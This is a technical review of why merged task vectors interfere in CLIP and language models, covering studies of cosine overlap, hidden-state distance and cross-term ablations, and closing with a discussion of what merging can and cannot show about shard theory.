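The cosine similarity of whole task vectors misses much of this overlap. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) measured both cosine similarity and overlap in a mid-sized CLIP model. The average cosine similarity between two tasks was 0.083, while the overlap between the sets of directions they used was 0.179, ten times the overlap expected by chance. Textures and scenes had about the same cosine similarity as satellite images and cars (0.078 versus 0.068), but clearly more overlap (0.206 versus 0.144). The paper also reports no evidence that interference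 is concentrated in a few layers, so one can't avoid it by leaving a few layers unmerged.

Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, report that angles only weakly predict how well models combine. They wanted to give each user a language model that knew only the subjects the user was allowed to ask about. They trained a separate small update for each subject, using a variant of LoRA that stores the direction and length of a weight change separately. They then merged two or three updates, either by taking the plain average or by averaging the directions and lengths separately. They reasoned that the second method should do better if direction were the main problem.

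The two methods gave almost identical results on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. With two subjects, both scored 0.53% on Llama 3.1, and they scored 1.24% and 1.23% on Mistral, another language model. But these scores are too low to support much of a conclusion. In a separate test of three subjects, Llama averaged 12.4% with individual updates and 0.7% without them. Merging seems to have destroyed nearly all the knowledge the updates had added, and no measure can predict differences between merges that all score half a per cent. The two methods are also very similar. When the updates have equal lengths, both methods produce results that point in the same direction, whatever the angle between the updates, and neither removes any overlap.

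Two other studies provide better evidence. Cao and colleagues found that neither the cosine similarity of task vectors nor the share of sign conflicts significantly predicted the loss from merging for any of their five methods. Zhu and colleagues found weak clusters among the directions of their task vectors in a model with 1.5 billion weights, but none in a model with 0.5 billion. The interaction ratio differed between code + safety and code + maths by about the same amount in both models, so the difference didn't depend on any clustering they could detect.

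The angles between task vectors do matter when they are small enough. McClendon recounts an experiment by Xiong and colleagues (2024), who increased the cosine similarity between task vectors while keeping each model's performance on its own task the same. The merged model collapsed. This doesn't contradict the other results, because ordinary task vectors are nearly orthogonal and small differences in the angles between them may mean little. The collapse also has more than one possible explanation. For example, if eight vectors share a component, their sum contains it eight times, which may simply push the model too far in that direction.

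One reason why orthogonal vectors can still interfere is that the effect of a weight change depends on the inputs. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) replaces the usual condition for orthogonality, that τA · τB = 0, with one of the form

τAᵀ Σ τB = 0

For a single linear layer, one can think of Σ as a matrix that records how the task's inputs vary. The two conditions agree only if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that the inputs vary equally in every direction. For example, the vectors A = (1, 1) and B = (1, −1) are orthogonal, but if every input is (1, 0), each vector adds 1 to the output and so changes the result on the other task's inputs.

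The effect of a weight change also depends on the base model. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) added together updates trained for different pretrained versions of one vision network. Each update did little harm to the models the others were trained for, and according to the paper, the near-orthogonality of the updates doesn't explain this by itself. An update trained for one network may act almost like a random change in another, even if the two have the same layout. A task vector is therefore a set of edits to a particular model rather than a self-contained skill.

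Tasks can interfere more when their weight changes point in less similar directions, which is the opposite of what people expect. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) studied models that learned tasks one after another, rather than merged models. On artificial tasks, the amount forgotten had a correlation of 0.994 with 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the smallest angle between the tasks' directions. This quantity is zero when the directions match and largest when they are perpendicular, so models forgot more when the directions differed more. Perhaps a second task that needs similar changes helps to preserve the first. Overlap can therefore indicate either cooperation or conflict between tasks, as Zhou and colleagues' predictions of which CLIP models would merge well had already suggested.

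### Differences between internal representations

In Cao and colleagues' study, the distance between two specialists' hidden states did predict the loss for every method except DARE. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a network passes from one layer to the next. The team measured the distance by running both models on five examples from each of eight tasks and comparing their hidden states in the last layer.

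They also merged all eight specialists at once and found that some tasks lost accuracy under every method. In a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights, accuracy on WNLI, a set of yes-or-no questions about what pronouns refer to, fell by 31 to 48%. Accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive fell by 2 to 4% under every method except DARE. The differences between tasks were statistically significant, but those between methods were not.

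On WNLI, the merged models with 14 billion weights got only 11 to 20% of the questions right, far below the 50% expected from guessing. They must have been answering the wrong way round, or in a form that the test didn't accept. So they may have kept the ability to work out the answers but expressed them using another task's labels.

Cao and colleagues prove a geometric limit on merging. If two specialists' hidden states are a distance Δ apart, no single state can be less than Δ/2 from both. The introduction to their paper gives a stricter limit than the theorem supports. The limit applies to a model that has to resemble both specialists on the same inputs, but a merged model needs to resemble the maths specialist only on maths questions and the code specialist only on code questions. The theorem also assumes that every weighted average of the specialists has a low training loss, which is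 hard to reconcile with the collapse it is meant to explain.

In a practical test, Cao and colleagues took a group of eight LoRA models and replaced the one whose hidden states differed most from the rest. The largest loss on any task in the group fell from 71% to 18% or 19%, depending on the replacement. But the model they removed was the one that had collapsed, so almost any replacement would probably have done better.

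A large distance between hidden states doesn't have to mean that two tasks are incompatible. If a and b are the changes that two specialists make to the base model's hidden state, the squared distance between the specialists is

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a · b

The distance between two task vectors a and b is large if they point in opposite directions, but also if just one of them is very long. In the merge of eight models, the model fine-tuned on WNLI was far from nearly all the others, which might mean only that its training moved it far from the base model. Correlations can't distinguish these possibilities, so we need an experiment that removes the interaction between the vectors but keeps their separate effects.

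### Following the interaction through a network

Zhu carried out such an experiment in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*. A language model processes text in a series of blocks, each of which updates the hidden state and passes it on. Zhu ran the base model, the two single-vector models and the merged model on the same prompt. At the last token of the prompt, the cross-term entering block ℓ is

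Iℓ = hℓ(A and B) − hℓ(A) − hℓ(B) + hℓ(base)

where hℓ is the hidden state in the model named in brackets. This is the four-model comparison again, applied inside the network. The cross-term is zero if the effects of A and B have added exactly up to that point. Most of the experiments used the same 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model and LoRA vectors as Zhu and colleagues' study of the interaction ratio.

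The cross-term grows as it passes through the network. To find out where it comes from, Zhu removed the cross-term from each block's input in the merged model and measured how the block's output changed. That change is the part of the cross-term that the block carries forward from its input, and the block creates the rest. On average, about 69% of the cross-term leaving a block was carried forward. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the figure was 65%.

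In Zhu's first measurements, the newly made part (the cross-term) was about the same size for every pair of tasks, but 75 to 90% of it was rounding error from 16-bit arithmetic. The cross-term is a small difference between four large numbers, so small errors in those numbers change it a lot. With more precise arithmetic, the cross-term for code + safety was almost twice as large as the one for code + maths.

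Zhu then removed the cross-term by replacing the merged model's hidden state with h(A) + h(B) − h(base) and letting the remaining blocks run normally. The table shows how much of the cross-term had returned by the end of the network:

| Removed before block (of 28) | Size at the end, compared with no removal |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 8 | 99% |
| 14 | 94% |
| 20 | 84% |

After early removal, the cross-term came back pointing in almost exactly its original direction. The later blocks still contain both task vectors, and the hidden state still carries the separate effects of both, so these blocks produce the same interaction again. The model doesn't store the cross-term in one place where a researcher could delete it.

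The cross-term can return in full even though each block mostly carries forward what it receives, because the 69% carried forward compounds over successive blocks. As a rough calculation, after ten blocks only about 2% of the final cross-term would come from the original (0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.02), and the blocks in between would have produced the rest.

Removing the cross-term late in the network made the output more additive. For code + safety, removing it before block 25 reduced the interaction ratio by 56%. Changes of the same size at right angles to the cross-term made the ratio worse, so the improvement depended on the direction of the change. But the merged model became no better at predicting text that the code specialist had written. That isn't very surprising, because a merge of two vectors at normal strength had lost almost nothing on Zhu's tests, so there was little to repair.

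### Removing the interaction doesn't repair a collapsed merge

To test a merge that really failed, Zhu added six task vectors with λ = 1.5. The score on programming problems fell from about 0.9 for the code model alone to 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67 in three training runs. If the interaction between the vectors had caused the drop, removing the cross-term should have recovered some of the lost score.

When Zhu removed the cross-term before block 25, the programming score didn't change in any of the three runs. Removing it at earlier points gave no consistent improvement either. When Zhu doubled it instead, the score fell from 0.40 to zero in one run and from 0.67 to 0.22 in another. The cross-term can therefore do harm when enlarged, but it hadn't broken these models.

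Zhu had edited only the last token of the prompt, so the model still made new cross-terms for every token of its answer. Zhu therefore ran a harder test that removed the cross-term at every position in the prompt and the answer, at up to three late blocks. The score improved in one run and got worse in the other two. Even with the hidden state held at the exact sum of the separate effects, all three runs scored between 0.25 and 0.39, compared with about 0.9 for the specialists.

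Removing a quarter of the cross-term in this way raised the programming score in all three runs, by 0.24, 0.10 and 0.01. But it also made the model worse at predicting the specialists' answers, and Zhu has no explanation for the difference.

A larger Qwen2.5 model, with 7 billion weights, gave a similar result. When Zhu merged three vectors with λ = 2, removing the cross-term at the last token of the prompt recovered at most 4% of the lost performance. Reducing λ worked much better. In the run with the largest losses, the average loss on a programming test fell from 30.2% at λ = 2 to 14.7% at λ = 1.5 and 10.5% at λ = 1.

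Zhu concludes that the vectors' separate effects cause the collapse and that the cross-term merely accompanies it. A vector can contribute to the collapse even if it wouldn't ruin the model by itself. Suppose a correct answer needs a score above 1, the code vector gives a score of 1.4, and each of five other vectors lowers it by 0.1. Any one of those five would leave the answer correct, but together they reduce the score to 0.9. The effects add exactly, so the merge has interference without interaction, the reverse of the two-weight network at the start of this report.

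This explanation also fits the results with masks and separate weights. A mask restores a skill by deleting most of what the other tasks changed, and keeping tasks on separate weights doesn't reduce the total effect of their changes on the output. The explanation also shows that measures based on disagreement can miss damage. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) defines interference at each weight as the variance of the change across the specialists, and notes that identical vectors then have zero interference, however much damage their shared change does.

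The same collapsed merge allowed Zhu to compare four merging methods. The table shows averages over the three runs, including the distance between the merged model's hidden states and those of the specialists:

| Method | Programming score | Distance from specialists | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 26.7 | 0.93 |
| Trimming only | 0.73 | 31.2 | 0.77 |
| Plain addition | 0.42 | 38.1 | 0.64 |
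| DARE | 0.18 | 44.7 | 0.68 |

The distance ranks the four methods correctly, while the interaction ratio is highest for the best one. Zhu suggests that trimming works because it limits how far the vectors move the model. This would fit the earlier evidence that much of the benefit of TIES comes from the size of the merged change. It would also explain why Cao and colleagues found that distances between hidden states were the best predictor.

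These results call for caution because the models had between 1 and 7 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models, and Zhu tested only LoRA vectors. Zhu also used only three training runs and arrived at the explanation about separate effects after seeing the results. For the smaller collapsed model, the base version had scored 0.96 on the programming problems before any fine-tuning, slightly more than the code specialist's 0.92. The merge therefore destroyed an ability from pretraining, which is weak evidence about how the model stores what it learned in fine-tuning. The 7-billion-weight model is more informative, since its base version solved only 31.5% of the maths problems and merged versions reached up to 60%.

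### Does additivity mean separate parts?

When the effects of two task vectors add up, it is tempting to think that the model has two separate parts, one for each skill. This doesn't follow, because effects can add exactly even when both vectors change all the same weights. Suppose two tasks change a 2 × 2 weight matrix as follows, with a semicolon between the rows:

ΔA = [0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5]
ΔB = [0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5]

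Suppose fine-tuning on task A changes four weights by ΔA = [0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5], and fine-tuning on task B changes the same weights by ΔB = [0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5]. The changes to two of the weights have opposite signs and cancel, so the sum is [1, 0; 0, 1]. But if task A's inputs always lie along (1, 1) and task B's along (1, −1), the merged model keeps both skills in full. For the input (1, 1), ΔA adds (1, 1) to the output and ΔB adds nothing, so the sum also adds (1, 1). Both tasks changed all four weights, so no weight belongs to just one skill.

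Qiu, Wu and Yao (2025), in *Superpose Singular Features for Model Merging*, build a merging method on this possibility. They split each task's weight change into input and output directions, and then look for one matrix that preserves all of these pairings. If a task's change turns input direction v into output direction u with strength σ, the merged change M has to satisfy

u · Mv = σ

Each pair of directions in each task has one such equation, and solving the equations together gives the strength that each pair should have in M. With these strengths, M can still add other tasks' directions to the output. Qiu and colleagues accept this because they expect that later layers can pick out the direction they need.

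Interaction between two vectors also doesn't show that they changed the same weights. In the two-weight network, vectors A and B changed different weights and still interacted. The experiment by Wang and colleagues with separate weights provides similar evidence from real networks, although it measured interference rather than interaction.

Effects can add even when the updates share one mechanism, since two identical vectors add exactly in a linear network. A failure to add can be a better clue that the mechanism is shared. For example, the effects of Nadaf's four updates for bad advice don't add, and this may be because all four strengthen the same persona. But other causes, such as a limit on how far the output can move, would produce the same result.

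### What merging can tell us about shard theory

Shard theory is a hypothesis about how training shapes an AI system's motives. It proposes that training gives the system several drives, each active in certain contexts, rather than one overall goal. For example, a chat model might have one drive to please the user and another to avoid dangerous topics, and the conversation would determine which is stronger.

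Merging experiments seem relevant because they can put two dispositions into one model and test whether each appears in its own context, but even a perfectly additive result would be weak evidence for separate drives. For example, an agent might always choose the action with the highest total of a × (pleasing the user) + b × (avoiding danger). Raising a and raising b would have exactly additive effects on every action's score, even though the agent has a single goal that combines both concerns.

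Suppose an agent has two separate drives, and only the stronger one controls its action at any moment. If their strengths are 3 and 2, raising the weaker drive to 2.5 doesn't change which one is in control, and neither does lowering the stronger drive to 2.5. Making both changes produces a tie, so their effects don't add even though the drives are separate.

Shard theory is also about what a single course of training produces, whereas in a merge researchers train each disposition separately and then add the weight changes, so any separation between dispositions may come from that procedure. The finding that interaction depends heavily on the prompt fits separate drives that respond to context, but it fits a single system that responds to context just as well.

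A more direct test would start with one model that acquired several dispositions in the same training run. Researchers could weaken one disposition and check whether the others stayed the same, including in new situations where the dispositions would lead to different actions. The others should keep their strength if the dispositions are separate drives, but would probably change too if they all come from a single goal. The result would still depend on whether the edit had isolated one disposition, which Nadaf's experiments suggest is hard to do.
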